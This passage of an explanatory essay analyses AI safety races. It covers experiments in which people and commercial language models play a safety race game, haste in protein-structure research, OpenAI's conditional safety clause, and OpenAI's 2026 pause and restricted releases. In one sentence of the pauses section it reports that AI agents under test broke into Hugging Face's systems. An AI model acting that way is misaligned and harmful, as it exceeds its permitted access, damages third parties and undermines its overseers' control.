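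The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance gives every pair of players its own baseline, so it mostly compares different rounds of the same race. In that regression, a rival's unsafe move raises the odds of an unsafe move by about a third for a player who has just been safe (p = 0.057), compared with about 90% in the other regression. Part of the link therefore also reflects some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, perhaps because the players had provoked each other early on or because two risk-takers happened to meet.

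Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as associations, not causal effects. The results are good evidence that people's choices in a race are correlated, but weak evidence about why. A new experiment could determine whether one player's move affects the other's by having a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random.

The experiment also leaves out most of what makes a race dangerous. The risks a player took could harm only that player, who could lose at most a few pounds. People who spend months deciding about a company's future might calculate more carefully, or feel more pressure from a rival.

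### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven commercial language models play the same game. The team included both researchers behind the human experiment. Each model received a written description of the state of the race and replied with a safe or unsafe move, while a separate program kept the score. Each model raced against copies of itself. The comparison uses 60 player records for each model and 340 for people.

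In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Pham and colleagues also give the share of unsafe moves at each level of risk for five of the models.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 0% |
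| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models made fewer unsafe moves as the risk rose, but the drop was much smaller than the equilibrium requires. The two GPT models hardly responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch, making unsafe moves in nearly all its decisions at low risk and almost none at high risk. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also made mostly safe moves at 60% risk (author's inference).

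A rival that opened with one unsafe move could beat such a cautious player, but a model racing against its own copy seldom meets one. Both copies receive nearly the same description and tend to reach the same answer, so a cautious model gets a cautious opponent. Two safe players each have an expected payoff of 59 at every level of risk, while two unsafe players each have 61 at 10% risk and 27 at 60%. GPT-5-nano's caution therefore lowered its pairs' expected payoffs slightly at 10% risk and raised them greatly at higher risks. The same policy would do badly against one of the Gemini models.

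GPT-5.4-nano matched people's average almost exactly, but its moves followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move from the state of the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closer to people on this measure, at 51%, although it was unsafe less than half as often as people.

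People also differed from one another far more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the records into eleven common patterns of play and found people in every pattern, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. A simulated industry made up of copies of one model would therefore lack the mix of cautious and reckless players that the tipping models depend on.

It is uncertain whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven larger or newer models may well do better, but good answers about the rules wouldn't prove that they can track the race or calculate payoffs.

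The models were also too sensitive to wording. Qwen made no unsafe moves when the story was about technology companies, but up to about a third of its moves were unsafe in other stories with identical rules. For the commercial models, changing one sentence about the company's executive from the most cautious description to the most daring raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play.

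Pham and colleagues also tested two of the models in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. These rates did not rise steadily with the number of players, whereas in the running example extra firms always lower safety. But each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding players also changed the payoffs in each round. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of competition itself, and they don't show how a language model would behave with a real company's money.

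### Scientists who race to publish

Laboratory games have known payoffs but trivial stakes. The stakes are higher in science, where careers depend on races and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied these races in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

This field is unusually easy to measure. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and groups similar structures, so Hill and Stein could see when several teams were working on the same structure. The archive also scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. One of these scores is resolution, the finest detail the experiment could detect, which doesn't depend on how persuasive the researcher's paper is.

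In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to let a project mature. Waiting improves the work but increases the risk that someone else will publish first. Important projects offer more credit, so they attract more teams, which leaves each team less time to be careful. The model therefore predicts the lowest-quality work on the most important projects.

In the running example, doubling the prize has no direct effect on safety, because it doubles both what a firm gains by winning and what it loses by spoiling its victory. But if the larger prize drew in a third firm, the equilibrium safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 (author's calculation).

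To measure importance, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would receive from facts that researchers knew before they started. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th:

- The important structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be part of a race, an increase of 60%.
- Teams finished them more than two months faster.
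- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations takes an average structure down to about the 24th percentile (author's calculation).

Hill and Stein's evidence suggests that the difficulty of solving important proteins doesn't fully explain the poor quality of their structures. Adjusting for measures of complexity made little difference to the link between importance and low quality. The link was also weaker among structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups have less reason to race, because only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the link, it should have been just as strong among these groups.

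This is strong evidence, although the groups may differ in other ways, such as equipment or methods. Hill and Stein therefore added a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers from several fields said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks on a more competitive project. Because the variation was random, differences between projects can't explain these answers, but the answers describe intentions rather than behavior. The archive and the survey together make a better case that competition causes haste than either would alone.

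Later teams in this field recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This usually took an entirely new experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on their assumptions.

Structural biologists could therefore learn from their mistakes and repair them, which would not be possible after a catastrophe. But a scientist who publishes a poor structure rarely suffers much for it, while a company that caused a disaster might lose everything, and fear of that loss could make it more careful than these scientists were. The study shows that racing makes people cut corners when others have to repair the damage, but not how far fear would restrain them if the damage were fatal.

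### A safety policy that depends on rivals

Company conduct is harder to interpret because outsiders can't see the payoffs. A company that takes more care may be giving up profit regardless of what its rivals do. It may instead be protecting its profits, in which case taking more care is its best response. Or it may be holding back only as long as its rivals do too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a rule about rivals and an account of its recent slowdown.

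The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of capability. At the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the Critical level, which is higher, it must also have them in place during development.

A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a condition it adopted "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI drew attention to the clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, so rivals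 could be expected to know about it.

This clause is a written conditional policy that makes safety levels complements by design, but only in one direction. It lets OpenAI lower its safety level when a rival does, but doesn't commit OpenAI to raising it when a rival does.

A firm can deter a rival from cutting safety by promising to match any cut. Suppose both firms in the running example are at full safety and A would immediately match any cut by B. B then gains no head start by cutting, and its payoff is half its own safety level, so it does best to stay at 1. Shops use the same logic when they promise to match any competitor's price.

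OpenAI's conditions weaken this deterrent. If B cuts safety from 1 to 0.82 and A stays at 1, the chance of disaster is 12%. If A matches the cut, the chance rises to 18%, which would break the condition on overall risk. A would therefore not match the cut, and B's expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.544 (author's calculations).

If B had already fallen to 0.5, the clause would let A make a larger cut, from 1 to 0.7, without increasing the chance of disaster, because B would win fewer races with its poor precautions. A's payoff would rise from 0.125 to 0.224, close to the 0.25 it could get by ignoring the risk and dropping to 0.5 (author's calculations). The clause therefore gives a firm little protection against a rival that trims its safeguards and much more against one that abandons them.

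Real safeguards have no agreed scale from 0 to 1, and OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether an adjustment would increase the risk. If it used the clause, it would have to announce this publicly, but outsiders would still have to take its judgement of the risk largely on trust.

A rival can also influence OpenAI's decisions without triggering the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, one more model adds less danger. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of a single release, but if every company reasons like this, each release makes the next one easier to justify. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary, so outsiders may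 not learn how much a rival's conduct counted.

### Pauses and restricted releases

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its rules. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pacing development, including by pausing internal training and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

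Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives a rare figure for the computing overhead of new monitoring, about 20%. If that applied to all the work behind a new model, a six-month job would take 7.2 months with the same computers. In Gan's example, arriving a month later lowers a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%, so this delay would lower it by about 3.3% (author's calculation). That is a real loss for a large company, but unlikely to take it out of the race.

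The timing suggests self-interest. A company whose software attacks other businesses risks lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so the incident gave OpenAI good commercial reasons to be more careful. In the running example, if A learns that its technology is 0.1 more likely to fail than it thought, while B stays at 0.5, A's best response rises from 0.5 to 0.57 (author's calculation). A firm that cares only about its own payoff would therefore slow down after bad news about its own product, even without a promise from its rival.

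Some of the new precautions also protect others. Cutting off internet access during training helps every company that a runaway agent might otherwise attack. OpenAI may have gone further than its own interest required, but to tell, an outsider would need to know how much delay its managers would have accepted for commercial reasons alone. Nobody has published that figure, and the managers may not know it.

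The slowdown also does not show whether OpenAI's restraint depends on what its rivals do. The company gives its own safety standards as the reason. OpenAI's response would be more revealing if a rival released a clearly stronger model while OpenAI was still holding one back. Continuing to wait would be evidence of a unilateral commitment, while releasing early would suggest that OpenAI had been patient because it judged that waiting carried little competitive risk.

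A withheld model is also ambiguous evidence of a cost, because outsiders can't see what it would have earned. GPT-6.1 Astra might have earned a great deal, or it might have been a small improvement that customers would barely have missed. Pausing a training run also frees computers for other uses, including serving paying customers, and outsiders can't see how the company used them.

OpenAI has also released powerful models to fewer people instead of withholding them. In September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that an earlier model, Astra, was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards for the model.

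On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model with a Critical rating, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company planned to extend access within weeks to every customer approved for its most advanced security work. OpenAI reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that the browser's maker, Mozilla, had begun to release fixes.

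A restricted release costs less than a pause because the company can still earn money and learn from its customers. It may even be the more profitable choice, since security firms have good reason to pay for a tool that attackers can't buy, and the company's reputation would suffer if criminals used it first. The restriction probably still reduces the danger to the public, even if it serves the company's interest. It may also last longer than a sacrifice would, because the company has no reason to abandon it while the incentive remains.

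OpenAI can change the framework behind these decisions. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and by August 2026, with Astra close to that level, it was rewriting the document. It may have been making the rules stricter. But a firm that can rewrite its rules when they begin to constrain it has not made the kind of commitment that would slow a rival in the two-firm example, where B takes more care only because A can't change its mind later.

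### Commitments that companies sign together

The White House Accord avoids one weakness of unilateral restraint, because no signatory has to move first. Gan still expects the race to continue, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

OpenAI, at least, already had much of what the accord calls for. Its 2025 framework assigned an internal group to review safeguards and provided for outside testing when the company thought a release warranted it. A committee of its foundation's board also oversees safety decisions. A company gives up little by promising to do what it mostly does already. It may even gain if the same promise is more expensive for a rival with weaker controls to keep.

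Signing together also hides each company's motive. One may have wanted the rules and waited for others to accept them, as a firm in an assurance game would. Another may have signed because it expected the rules to change nothing, or because refusing would have looked bad. Their motives would show only later, for instance if an outside auditor objected to a profitable release and the company had to choose between delaying it and overruling the auditor.
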